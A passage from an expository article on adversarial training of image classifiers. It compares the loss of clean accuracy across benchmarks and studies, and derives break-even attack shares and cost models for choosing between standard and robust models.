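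| Clean only | With perturbation bias | 99.17% | 98.88% | 89.54% | 53.88% |
| Adversarial only | Plain LeNet | 95.54% | 99.01% | 65.64% | 91.49% |
| Both | Plain LeNet | 99.09% | 97.01% | 89.49% | 94.98% |
| Both | With perturbation bias | 99.13% | 97.62% | 89.65% | 95.39% |

On MNIST, accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 18.08% for the first network to 98.88% for the second, though neither had seen an adversarial example in training. The second network also lost no accuracy on clean inputs. If the gain were real, there would be almost no trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy on this task.

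On MNIST, the network with the perturbation bias was more accurate against FGSM when it trained only on clean images (98.88%) than when it also trained on FGSM examples (97.62%). These results give good reason for doubt, because training against an attack would not normally make a network worse at resisting it.

Several rows also show higher accuracy on attacked images than on clean ones. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always submit the original image. The plain LeNet trained on adversarial FashionMNIST images classifies 91.49% of attacked images correctly but only 65.64% of clean ones, so FGSM was clearly far from the worst-case attack on this network. The likely explanation is label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbations from the correct label, so a network trained on them can learn to predict the label from the noise pattern.

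Wen and Itti vary ε and the structure of the bias, but every attack they report is one-step FGSM. Their results therefore don't show whether the network is robust or its gradient has become uninformative (gradient masking). A multi-step PGD attack would have been easy to run, because the perturbation bias is constant once training ends and nothing in the network blocks the gradient by design. Until someone runs that attack, 98.88% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

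### Checks for gradient masking

Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara (2026), in *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models*, ran the kind of checks that the LeNet experiment lacked. Their models work out where a photograph was taken by finding the most similar picture in a database of images with known locations. They tested their own defence in four ways:

- A 100-step attack and a simpler 20-step attack should give nearly the same result. They agreed to within 0.4 percentage points.
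- Five times as many steps, or three starting points instead of one, should find little that the first attack missed. Neither changed the result at all.
- Accuracy should fall to about zero when the budget is very large. At about 32/255, it did.
- Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, and it never rose.

A defence that hides its gradient will often fail at least one of these checks, but one that passes them all may still be hiding it. Kira and colleagues note that they ran neither gradient-free attacks nor attacks transferred from other models.

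Ranking attacks often use a score that is cut off at zero whenever the model is right by a comfortable margin. The gradient is then zero too, so the attack never starts on those images and the model appears to resist it. Kira and colleagues also avoided this gradient masking by using the score without the cut-off.

Thorough tests take a long time. A single 20-step attack on all 27,592 queries in one test set takes about 6.6 hours for each model and budget, so the evaluation covered at most 1,000 queries per set.

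### VanillaBench: the loss of clean accuracy

RobustBench reports a robust model's clean accuracy but not the accuracy a standard model would have reached. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models in four RobustBench tracks. It subtracts a standard reference model's clean accuracy from each robust model's, so a negative gap means the robust model is worse on clean images.

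The size of the gap depends on the reference, and Bunzel uses several. From Papers with Code, a public collection of benchmark results, he takes the best standard model, the median, and the median of the top ten, each with and without models that used extra training data. He also compares each robust model with the best standard model available by the year the robust model was published, and with a standard model of the same or a similar architecture.

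| Track | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best | Gap to median | Gap to matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −12.01 | −11.41 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −7.71 | −7.11 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −29.47 | −24.34 | −17.47 | −13.96 |
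| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −17.88 | −9.48 | −8.52 | −8.52 |

The gaps are in percentage points. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with a hundred classes. The year-matched gaps differ from the gaps to the best model by only about a tenth of a point, because the best standard models appeared early and no later model has beaten them on these leaderboards.

On ImageNet, the gap to the best standard model is 17.88 points, more than twice the 8.52-point gap to a matched architecture. The best standard model, CoCa, reaches 91.0%, but its developers trained it on an enormous additional collection of images, while 29 of the 30 robust models used no extra data. The larger gap therefore includes differences in data and scale as well as the effect of adversarial training. Bunzel's filter for extra data doesn't fix this, since the best score stays at 91.0% with the filter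 on. The larger gap is the relevant loss for somebody who could deploy CoCa, but the matched gap is a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy.

These gaps look larger when expressed as error rates. In the matched ImageNet comparison, the average robust model misclassifies about 27% of clean images, compared with about 18% for its standard counterpart. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, the clean error rate more than doubles, from roughly 5% to 12%.

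The averages include weak models from as early as 2018, so a developer choosing today could do better. The ten most robust models on the main CIFAR-10 track trail the best standard model by 5.85 points on average, less than half the overall gap. The top ten trail by 13.06 points on ImageNet and by 21.21 on CIFAR-100. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those from 2024, the latest year in the comparison. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with a standard one, has the smallest gap to the best standard model on the main CIFAR-10 track, at 4.27 points.

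### How far to trust the matched gaps

Bunzel matched 184 of the 186 models to a reference, but for 94 of them he used a related architecture as a proxy because nobody had published a standard accuracy for the exact one. All 94 proxies are among the 154 matches in the CIFAR tracks, since the 30 ImageNet matches are exact.

Some proxies probably make the loss of clean accuracy look too small. Many CIFAR-10 defences use WideResNet-70-16, a very large network, but its reference accuracy is the 95.34% of the much smaller WideResNet-40-8. Bunzel lists WideResNet-28-10, which is also smaller than the 70-16, at 96.0%, and a standard WideResNet-70-16 would presumably do at least as well. This casts doubt on the claim that the most robust ℓ2 model, with 95.51% clean accuracy, beats its standard counterpart by 0.17 points. Among exact matches on that track, no robust model has higher clean accuracy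 than its standard counterpart.

On CIFAR-100, a proxy appears to be wrong in the other direction. Bunzel reports that the most robust model there has 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its matched reference. That puts the reference at 95.34%, which is the CIFAR-10 accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 and almost as high as the best CIFAR-100 result on the leaderboard, 96.08%. The CIFAR-100 comparison seems to have used a CIFAR-10 figure by mistake. The 13.96-point gap from exact matches is therefore more reliable than the headline gap of 17.47, although it is based on only ten models.

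Some of the study's figure captions contradict its tables, so the tables are the better source. One caption gives 64% as the maximum clean accuracy of robust CIFAR-10 models, but the average in the tables is 87.49%.

### The same network before and after

A cleaner comparison is to measure the same network before and after adversarial training. Wang and colleagues did this with three pretrained image models at a budget of 8/255. Two are versions of the vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a series of patches, and the third, Swin-B, is a related design. TinyImageNet is a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. Before adversarial training, all three models had a robust accuracy of zero.

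| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | AutoAttack accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 96.26% | 85.04% | 41.16% |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 94.49% | 83.09% | 40.53% |
| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 87.26% | 72.00% | 35.92% |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 86.10% | 64.14% | 22.58% |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 80.94% | 58.82% | 14.92% |

Clean accuracy falls by 11 to 22 points, more than in most of Bunzel's matched gaps. One likely reason is that his collection includes many models whose developers had worked hard to reduce the loss, while these models used plain adversarial training with a short schedule. The tradeoff also gets worse as the task gets harder. On CIFAR-10, ViT-B loses 11 points of clean accuracy and gains 41 points of robust accuracy, but on TinyImageNet it loses 22 points and gains only 15.

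### Text

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) found a cost of similar size in an early study of text, *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. They trained small networks to classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. Their attacker could replace any word with a similar one, such as "films" with "movies", so a typical review had about 10³¹ permitted versions.

PGD doesn't apply directly to text, because there is no small step from one word to the next. Jia and colleagues judged that searching for bad substitutions at every training step would be too slow, so they used interval bound propagation. This method starts with the range of input values that each word's permitted substitutes span, then computes lower and upper bounds on every unit's value, layer by layer. This gives an upper limit on the loss under any combination of permitted substitutions, and training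 reduces this limit together with the ordinary loss. Each pass through the data took two to four times as long as in standard training.

Clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 75%. The method can also prove, as AutoAttack can't, that the network classifies 74.2% of the reviews correctly under every permitted substitution. The strongest attack that Jia and colleagues ran left accuracy at 75.0%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%. These networks are tiny compared with current language models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

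### Robots

Test-set accuracy may not show how much a drop in accuracy matters in use. This is easier to see with a robot, because people can watch it do the whole task. In 2021, Lechner and others concluded that adversarial training was a net loss for robots when judged on the whole task. Lechner and colleagues revisited the question a year later with larger networks, vision transformers and improved training methods, testing 456 models in all.

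In one experiment, researchers trained networks on summer and winter driving to steer a simulated car from camera images, then counted how often the car left the road. Most of the standard models completed all 200 test runs in those seasons without a crash, while none of the models adversarially trained with large perturbation budgets could drive safely. Adversarial training made every model worse in autumn and at night, conditions missing from the training data.

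The other main experiment used three hand gestures that control a mobile robot. Earlier trials on the real robot had suggested that it needs a validation accuracy above 90% to work acceptably. A standard ResNet-50 had 93.5% accuracy on newly collected test images. This fell to 86.1% with a training budget of 1/255, 76.0% with 2/255, and 68.6% with 4/255. Accuracy under attack, measured on a separate validation set, rose from 2.3% to 77.0%.

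Several other networks failed in a way that can be missed when looking only at a robustness score. A ResNet-101 trained at 8/255 reached about 42% accuracy on the test images and 44% under attack, nearly the same as the share of "idle" images in each set. It had apparently learned to classify every image as "idle". Such a network is useless, but it looks stable under attack because no perturbation can change a constant output.

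Lechner and colleagues conclude that the harm to clean accuracy still outweighs the benefits "by an order of magnitude". This can't refer to points of accuracy, since the ResNet-50 lost about 25 and gained about 75. The phrase makes more sense if the benefits are the few points that newer training methods win back, a comparison they make elsewhere. The driving experiment also measured crashes only when there was no attack. It shows that adversarial training can ruin a controller for ordinary use, but not whether the defence would be worthwhile for a car under frequent attack.

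One of their results is an encouraging exception. The largest vision transformer, trained at 8/255 with a method that also perturbs the network's weights, reached 88.9% accuracy on clean test images and 89.7% under attack on the validation set. After standard training, the same network reached only 85.9% on clean images. The adversarially trained version's clean accuracy was still about 5 points below that of the best model with standard training, a much smaller transformer that reached 94.1%.

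### Place recognition

Kira and colleagues evaluated plain adversarial training under a limit they set before the experiments: a defence was acceptable only if it lowered clean accuracy on their validation images by at most 5 points. A deployer might well adopt the same rule. Accuracy here is the share of photographs for which the top match in the database shows the right place.

The two pretrained models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, had accuracies between 69% and 94%, depending on the test set, but an attack with a budget of only 1/255 cut these to 0.2% or less. Plain adversarial training never kept either model's loss within the 5-point limit. After only 600 training updates, SuperVLAD had already lost 9.5 points and BoQ 6.9. With the limit raised to 10 points, the best versions still averaged only 21.7% and 28.7% under attacks at 2/255 and 4/255. The researchers' modified method, ARAFT, did meet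 the 5-point limit.

When they ignored the limit and chose the most robust version of each model, the loss on new images varied enormously:

| Test set | SuperVLAD, loss of clean accuracy | BoQ, loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pitts30k | 5.5 points | 5.8 points |
| MSLS | 22.7 points | 21.9 points |
| SPED | 26.9 points | 29.3 points |
| Nordland | 34.9 points | 41.0 points |

SPED and Nordland contain changes of season and lighting that are far from anything in the training data. After adversarial training, BoQ fell from 90.7% to about 50% on Nordland, and SuperVLAD lost 34.9 points. Adversarial training is not responsible for the whole loss, because SuperVLAD lost 6.5 points on Nordland even when fine-tuned without attacks. That leaves about 28 points attributable to adversarial training.

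A deployer who had measured the performance loss only on Pitts30k would have been badly misled, so Kira and colleagues recommend measuring it on data from the place where the system will run. But the loss doesn't always grow when conditions change. Adversarial training lowered the accuracy of Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model by 11.2 points on ordinary images and by 7.4 points on images heavily corrupted with effects such as blur and noise.

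### Fine-tuning without a defence

Developers can also lose robustness by pursuing clean accuracy. In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning*, Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on new tasks using seven non-adversarial methods. They attacked the model frequently during fine-tuning, using 15-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255.

On Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 categories, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 updates. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% after some 400 updates, then fell to about 10% by the end of training. It rose and fell in the same way with every fine-tuning method. A developer who monitors only clean accuracy would train past the peak and lose more than half of the model's robust accuracy without noticing.

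These tests use an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10, so even 25% is weak protection, and stopping early cannot replace a defence. Li and colleagues also found that the best fine-tuning method depended on the difficulty of the task. Adjusting only the network's bias terms gave the best balance between the two accuracies on simple tasks, while adapting the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the image, worked better on harder ones.

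## What a mostly clean input stream implies for the choice of model

Whether a defence is worth an 8-point drop in clean accuracy depends partly on how often the model is attacked. Most deployed models are attacked sometimes, but most of their inputs are clean. To choose between a standard and a robust model, a deployer therefore needs to know both models' accuracies, the share ρ of inputs that are attacked, and the ratio k of the harm from an error on an attacked input to the harm from an error on a clean one.

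### The expected cost of a model

Let one error on a clean input cost one unit. A fraction 1 − ρ of the inputs are clean, and the model's error rate on them is 1 minus its clean accuracy. The other inputs are attacked. The model's error rate on those is 1 minus its robust accuracy, and each error costs k units. The average cost is therefore

expected cost per input = (1 − ρ)(1 − clean accuracy) + kρ(1 − robust accuracy)

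Suppose that switching from the standard model to the robust one loses a points of clean accuracy and gains r points of robust accuracy. The switch adds (1 − ρ)a to the expected cost and takes kρr off it. The robust model is cheaper when the saving is larger, which means

ρ / (1 − ρ) > a / (k · r)

The two models cost the same at the break-even attack share:

ρ* = a / (a + k · r)

When attacks are rare, ρ/(1 − ρ) is almost the same as ρ, so a/(k · r) is a good approximation to ρ*.

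On the main CIFAR-10 track of Bunzel's VanillaBench comparison, the average robust model has 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. A standard model of matching architecture has about 95.08% clean accuracy, and we can assume that it fails every attack. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, the standard model makes about 487 errors on the clean inputs and 100 on the attacked ones, or 587 in total. The robust model makes about 1,238 errors on the clean inputs and 47 on the attacked ones, or 1,285 in total. It therefore prevents about 53 successful attacks but makes about 751 more errors on clean inputs.

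If all errors are equally harmful, the standard model is clearly better. But if a successful attack does as much harm as 100 ordinary errors, the standard model's total harm is equivalent to about 10,500 ordinary errors and the robust model's to about 5,900.

### Break-even shares on four benchmarks

The same calculation works for all four VanillaBench tracks. For each track, the table uses the average robust accuracy and the average loss of clean accuracy compared with a matched architecture, again assuming that the standard model fails every attack.

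| Track | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained | ρ* at k = 1 | ρ* at k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 points | 53.44 points | 12.4% | 0.14% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 points | 76.36 points | 4.4% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 points | 32.12 points | 35.2% | 0.54% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 points | 46.69 points | 15.4% | 0.18% |

If errors on adversarial and clean inputs do equal harm (k = 1), attackers would have to supply between about one input in 23 and one in three before the average robust model became the better choice. Few deployers of an image classifier would expect that many. If an error on an adversarial input does 100 times as much harm (k = 100), the threshold falls to between one input in 2,200 and one in 190. The ratio k therefore matters more than the choice of benchmark, and it is the number that researchers can tell a deployer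 least about.

A deployer with a rough estimate of ρ can use the formula to find how harmful a successful attack would have to be. At an attack share of 1%, k must exceed 14 on the main CIFAR-10 track and 18 on ImageNet. At 0.1%, roughly the upper bound from an audit that finds no attacks in 3,000 random inputs, k must exceed about 140 on CIFAR-10 and 180 on ImageNet.

Most of the simplifications in the table make the robust models look better than they are. Some standard models resist a few attacks, and measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so the true gain is probably smaller. The deployer may also have a better alternative than a standard model of the same architecture. On ImageNet, the average robust model loses 17.88 points against the best standard model, which raises the break-even share ρ* to 28%. The CIFAR-100 row instead makes the robust models look worse, because its matched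 gap appears to include a mistaken reference. With exact matches only, the loss is 13.96 points and ρ* is 30%.

The best robust models do better than these averages. The most robust CIFAR-10 model breaks even with the best standard one when 7.3% of inputs are attacks. Plain adversarial training on a harder task does much worse. The pretrained model that Wang and colleagues trained on TinyImageNet lost 22 points of clean accuracy and gained 15 points of robust accuracy. If errors on clean and attacked inputs were equally harmful, it would be worth using only if at least about 60% of inputs were attacks.

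### Thresholds of 17% and 10%

In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) derived the same break-even share for k = 1. They complained that most papers on attacks and defences assume that either all inputs are attacks or none are. For the cases in between, they plotted each model's overall accuracy as ρ rises from 0 to 1. Each plot is a straight line from the model's clean accuracy to its robust accuracy, and two models break even where their lines cross.

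For the larger CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, they put the crossing at about 17%. Adversarial training had reduced its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, a loss of 7.9 points. If the robust network has the 46% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported against a strong white-box attack, and the standard one fails every time, then

ρ* = 7.9 / (7.9 + 46) ≈ 15%

A threshold of 17% would require a gain of only about 39 points, so Samsinger and colleagues probably used slightly different robust accuracies. The difference is too small to affect any practical decision.

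The second example is FreeAT, a form of adversarial training that reuses gradients to save computation. Its published versions differ in m, the number of times training repeats each batch of images. When attacks make up less than about 10% of inputs, the undefended model classifies the most inputs correctly. The version with m = 2 is best between about 10% and 30%, and the version with m = 8 is best above that. The versions with m = 4 and m = 10 are never best. FreeAT's developers recommended m = 8, but a deployer who expects 15% of inputs to be attacks would do better with m = 2, and one who expects 5% would do better with the undefended model.

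### The 7.1% plot and the defence behind it

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) gives a lower and earlier threshold. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier computes for each class before turning them into probabilities. Adversarial logit pairing, or ALP, adds a penalty to the training loss when the logits for a clean image differ from those for its adversarial copy. This trains the network to give both images similar logits as well as the same label.

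On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported that a network trained with adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was 27.9% accurate against white-box attacks, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network and 3.9% for one trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images without ALP. The attacks were targeted, which makes them harder for the attacker than untargeted ones. The ALP network's accuracy on clean images was 72%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a plot from this work in which ALP does better than the undefended network once attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. The model trained on the mixture without ALP is never the best choice in the plot, although it is better than ALP on clean images and better than the undefended network on attacked ones. If the plot uses the reported robust accuracies, a threshold of 7.1% implies that ALP lowered clean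 accuracy by only about 2 points.

Kannan and colleagues measured the 27.9% accuracy using attacks of at most 10 steps. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on the released ImageNet model, and its accuracy fell to 0.6% against targeted attacks and 0.1% against untargeted ones. ALP had made the loss surface bumpier, so the attack needed more steps but still succeeded. With a gain of at most 0.6 points on adversarial inputs and a loss of about 2 points on clean ones, ALP would break even only if nearly 78% of inputs were adversarial.

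Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues had also tested a model that used ALP without ordinary adversarial training, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended combining the two. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) trained and tested the combination, along with logit squeezing, a related method that takes little compute and penalises large logits. They attacked each model first with PGD at its default setting of 10 steps, then with 400 larger steps and 100 random starting points. The break-even shares below are calculated from the accuracies they reported, at k = 1 and a budget of 16/255.

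| Defence and dataset | Clean accuracy lost | Robust accuracy gained, default attack | ρ* | Robust accuracy gained, strongest attack | ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing, CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 27.0 points | 5% | 1.7 points | 43% |
| ALP alone, CIFAR-10 | 11.5 points | 23.6 points | 33% | 10.7 points | 52% |
| Training on half clean, half attacked images, CIFAR-10 | 9.2 points | 18.6 points | 33% | 7.3 points | 56% |
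| The same plus ALP, Tiny ImageNet | 7.8 points | 22.4 points | 26% | 13.1 points | 37% |

Mosbach and colleagues conclude that logit squeezing gives no real robustness but that ALP may give some, though much less than its inventors claimed. The last row is the closest test of the combination that Kannan and colleagues recommended. Its threshold is 37%, but that figure comes from a different dataset and network, so it cannot simply replace the 7.1%.

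The first row is the most worrying for a deployer. Under the default attack, logit squeezing appears to be worth using once 5% of inputs are attacks, and so appears to be the best defence in the table. Under a thorough attack, the threshold is 43%. An inflated robust accuracy always lowers ρ*, so a deployer who relies on a weak test will adopt defences too readily.

### Raff and colleagues' cost model

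Raff and colleagues reach a similar formula from the side of business risk. They write A for the standard model's clean accuracy, z for the clean accuracy that the robust model loses, and p for the fraction of predictions that are attacks. With equal costs for all errors, their two models break even when

z = A · p

If a standard model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the largest acceptable loss in accuracy is 0.95 × 1% = 0.95 points, so a robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. The VanillaBench averages all show much larger losses.

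This calculation assumes that every attack on the standard model succeeds and every attack on the robust model fails. Raff and colleagues call the second assumption optimistic. In their equation, the robust model is as accurate on attacked inputs as on clean ones, and no model on the four tracks is that good on average. If the robust model had the 53.44% robust accuracy of the main CIFAR-10 track, it would need 94.46% clean accuracy to match the standard model overall, only 0.54 points below the standard model's clean accuracy.

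Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of training a robust model, D. The equation in their preprint contains a sign error. It subtracts the cost of attacks on the robust model where it should add it, as though each successful attack earned the company money. The solution they give below it is the correct one for a plus sign:

c = D / (A · p − z)

where c is the cost of one error. All the other terms are costs per prediction, so D has to be one as well. Suppose that robust training costs an extra $50,000 and the company uses the model for 10 million predictions, which makes D half a cent. With A = 95%, p = 1% and z = 0.5 points, the robust model pays off if an error costs more than $0.005 / 0.0045, or about $1.11. If z is larger than A · p, no cost of error will justify the robust model, because it makes more mistakes in total and costs more to train.

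From this model, Raff and colleagues advise most companies against building robust models. They wrongly claim that a robust model helps most when the standard model is least accurate. In their own formula, the benefit grows with the standard model's accuracy, A, because an inaccurate model has fewer correct answers for an attacker to spoil. Their advice doesn't depend on this claim, since it follows from low attack shares and accuracy losses of several points.

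### The attacker who changes nothing

Gilmer and colleagues argue that clean accuracy is part of security as well as a service to ordinary users. In what they call the test set attack, the attacker submits unmodified inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. Any model with a clean error rate above zero is open to this attack, and a defence that raises that rate makes the model more vulnerable to it.

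On the main CIFAR-10 track, an attacker who submits unmodified images would need about 20 on average to find one that the matched standard model misclassifies, and 8 to find one that the average robust model misclassifies. With ten images, the attacker has about a 40% chance of finding at least one error in the standard model and 74% in the robust one. In the formula, each model's accuracy under this attack equals its clean accuracy, so the "gain" r is negative and the robust model is worse at every attack share.

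People do attack models this way. Users of "Not Hotdog", a popular phone app that judged whether a photograph showed a hot dog, shared pictures on Twitter that fooled it, including barely staged photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone. Presumably few of them knew anything about machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues also tried a slightly more active attack on the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, then the best defence on that dataset for small ℓ∞ perturbations. They drew a line at a random angle across each digit, which left the digit readable, and the median number of tries before an error was 6. A gain in robust accuracy therefore belongs in the formula only if real attackers will use the kind of attack it was measured against.

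Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, disagrees with this argument in a subsection of his own. He points out that test sets don't necessarily resemble the conditions in which a model will run. For security, he thinks the total volume of errors usually matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. FGSM, for example, produces a single point near each image. Together these points have zero volume, yet most undefended models misclassify nearly all of them. A standard model may therefore have very few errors in total and still be trivial to attack.

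Gilmer and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this point. On a synthetic dataset, attackers could reliably find errors that random sampling would almost never have found, because the model's error rate was below one in 100 million.

Which view applies depends on what the attacker needs. Someone who wants to get any one of many prohibited pictures past a filter can use any error, so a higher clean error rate helps them. Someone who needs a particular face or document to pass gains little from random errors on other inputs, and for this attacker a model that is easy to manipulate is the greater danger. The number of permitted tries also matters. Gilmer and colleagues note that a social media site might ban an uploader after the first prohibited picture, which would leave little opportunity to wait for a lucky error. But repeatability, one of Goodfellow's criteria, doesn't always separate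 clean errors from adversarial ones, because a fixed model that misclassifies an unmodified photograph will usually do so again.

Despite this disagreement, Goodfellow also thinks that deployers should estimate their actual conditions. He considers it too optimistic in most cases to assume attackers are never present, and too pessimistic to assume they always are. He offers the 7.1% plot as one way to choose a model for conditions between these extremes.

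### When attackers respond to the defence

Attackers decide whether to attack, and the defence affects that decision, but the break-even formula treats ρ as independent of the defence. Samsinger and colleagues model this as a game in which the defender and attacker choose at the same time. The defender chooses a standard or a robust model, or picks between them at random. The attacker controls at most a fraction r_max of the inputs and chooses whether to attack them.

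Suppose that an attack costs O to prepare, earns G if it succeeds and costs a further F if it fails. With a success rate s, the attacker's expected profit is G·s − F·(1 − s) − O, which is positive when

s > (O + F) / (G + F)

If an attack costs $1, earns $100 and carries no penalty for failure, it is worthwhile at any success rate above 1%. An average robust CIFAR-10 model still lets through about 47% of attacks, so it would not deter this attacker. The attacker uses every input available, and ρ equals r_max whatever the defender does. Samsinger and colleagues expect this to be the usual case, because attacks are cheap and rarely punished by law. They therefore advise leaving the classifier undefended when r_max is no higher than ρ*, and suggest that r_max may realistically be as low as 1%.

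The outcome changes when a failed attack is expensive for the attacker. If F is $200, for example because a failed attempt may lead to prosecution, the attacker needs a success rate above 201/300, or 67%. Attacking the standard model still pays, but attacking the robust one doesn't. If the attacker doesn't attack, the defender prefers the more accurate standard model, which makes attacking pay again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, and if r_max is high enough, the only equilibrium is for both sides to randomise. With the CIFAR-10 averages, the defender uses the standard model 38% of the time, and the attacker attacks 12.4% of all inputs, which equals ρ*. Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such an equilibrium matters in practice, because a slight change by either side gives the other a reason to abandon it.

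Real attackers can usually study a system before deciding, whereas the players in this game choose simultaneously. If the defender commits to a model first, deterrence makes the robust model more attractive. In the $200 example, the robust model then faces no attacks and loses only 7.59 points on clean inputs, while the standard model faces the full r_max. The two models perform equally well when r_max is 7.59/95.08, or 8.0%, compared with 12.4% when attackers ignore the defence. This is the same formula that Raff and colleagues use. It assumes that attacks on the robust model do no extra harm, which is reasonable if the attacker gives up but too optimistic if the attacker keeps trying.

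Measuring ρ on the system already in use can also mislead a deployer. A bank with a robust fraud model may see few attacks because the model discourages them, and the attack share could rise if the bank replaced it with a standard one. The share can also vary over time. Since the expected cost is linear in ρ, a deployer who has to keep one model needs the average share over its whole period of use. Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are attacks on 99 days out of 100, and 50% on the remaining day. If traffic is the same every day, the average is 0.6%. With k = 100 and the main CIFAR-10 figures, the threshold is 0.14%, so the robust model has the lower expected cost over the whole period, even though the standard model is better on 99 of the 100 days.

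### When errors have unequal costs

Samsinger and colleagues assume that k = 1 throughout. Raff and colleagues use the same value in their worked example but give a good reason to reject it. When a bank approves a loan by mistake, an honest borrower may return the money or a court may compel repayment, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that won't cooperate. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally, though their costs may differ by orders of magnitude.

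Suppose an error on an honest case costs the bank $1,000 and an error on a fraudulent one costs $50,000, so k = 50. If a robust model lost 2 points of clean accuracy and gained 50 points of robust accuracy, its break-even share of adversarial inputs would be 2/(2 + 50 × 50), or 0.08%. At equal costs it would be 3.8%.

The cost ratio can also be less than 1. Gilmer and colleagues note that a spam filter does more harm by hiding an important email than by letting an advertisement through. At k = 0.1, the break-even share on the main CIFAR-10 track would rise from 12% to 59%. The same filter may need a different k for phishing emails, which can harm their victims far more than advertisements do.

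A single k is therefore an average over many possible losses, and one rare, very large loss can dominate it. The $77 million tax fraud in China would have far exceeded the cost of any plausible number of ordinary face-recognition errors. A deployer whose records contain no such event will underestimate k, possibly by a lot.

### When one success is enough

The formula also assumes that each attacked input is a separate trial. Robust accuracy is an average over test images that the attacker didn't choose, but many attackers can choose their starting point and try again. Against a model with 53.44% robust accuracy, an attacker who prepares five different images has a 96% chance that at least one will work, if the outcomes are independent:

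1 − 0.5344⁵ ≈ 0.96

The attacker can then submit the successful image thousands of times, or sell it. Robust accuracy on that stream of attacks is close to zero, even though the model is as robust as its benchmark score indicates, so the gain r shrinks towards zero and ρ* rises towards 100%. An attacker who has to use one input, such as their own face, can't do this as easily, so the measured robust accuracy is a better guide in such cases.

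A robust model may mostly just delay a persistent attacker. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) attacked two CIFAR-10 models of the same design using queries that returned only the final labels. After 5,000 queries per image, one standard attack needed an average ℓ2 perturbation of 0.41 against the normally trained model and 0.75 against the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy from 91.69% to 87.76%. In practice, according to the paper, the attacker has to send more queries or accept a more visible change. This could still be worthwhile if someone at the company notices the attack in the meantime, but the formula has no term for that benefit.

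### Attack shares hidden in evaluations

Some evaluations set a share of attacks but don't present it as an estimate of real use. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues tested defences that watch the stream of queries for signs of an attack, so they had to mix attacks with benign queries. In all their main experiments, each query had a 0.5 probability of coming from the attacker. They also tested their trained defence with no attacks, but didn't test any share between 0 and 50%. An even mixture gives both sides plenty of examples to learn from, but it is far above the 1% attack share that Samsinger and colleagues consider realistic.

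Anyone who ranks models by the plain average of clean and robust accuracy makes the same assumption, since that average is the expected accuracy on a stream in which half the inputs are attacks. The mixed training that Kannan and colleagues used also builds in this assumption. It gives equal weight to the losses on clean and attacked images, which is the right objective when ρ = 50% and errors on the two kinds of input are equally harmful.

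If half of all inputs are attacks, the average robust model is preferable on all four VanillaBench tracks, even CIFAR-100, where it loses 17 points of clean accuracy. On the main CIFAR-10 track, the robust model then classifies 70.5% of inputs correctly, compared with 47.5% for the matched standard model. If only 1% of inputs are attacks, the standard model does better, classifying 94.1% correctly, compared with 87.2% for the robust model.

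## Why robust training lowers clean accuracy

If adversarial training did not lower clean accuracy, the break-even attack share would be zero, and a robust model would be the better choice for anyone who expected even a few attacks and had the resources for the extra training. Researchers disagree about whether a model can be robust without losing clean accuracy. Some think the loss comes from the classification task itself, so no training method could remove it. Others attribute it to a shortage of training data, current training methods, or benchmarks that mark some sensible answers wrong.

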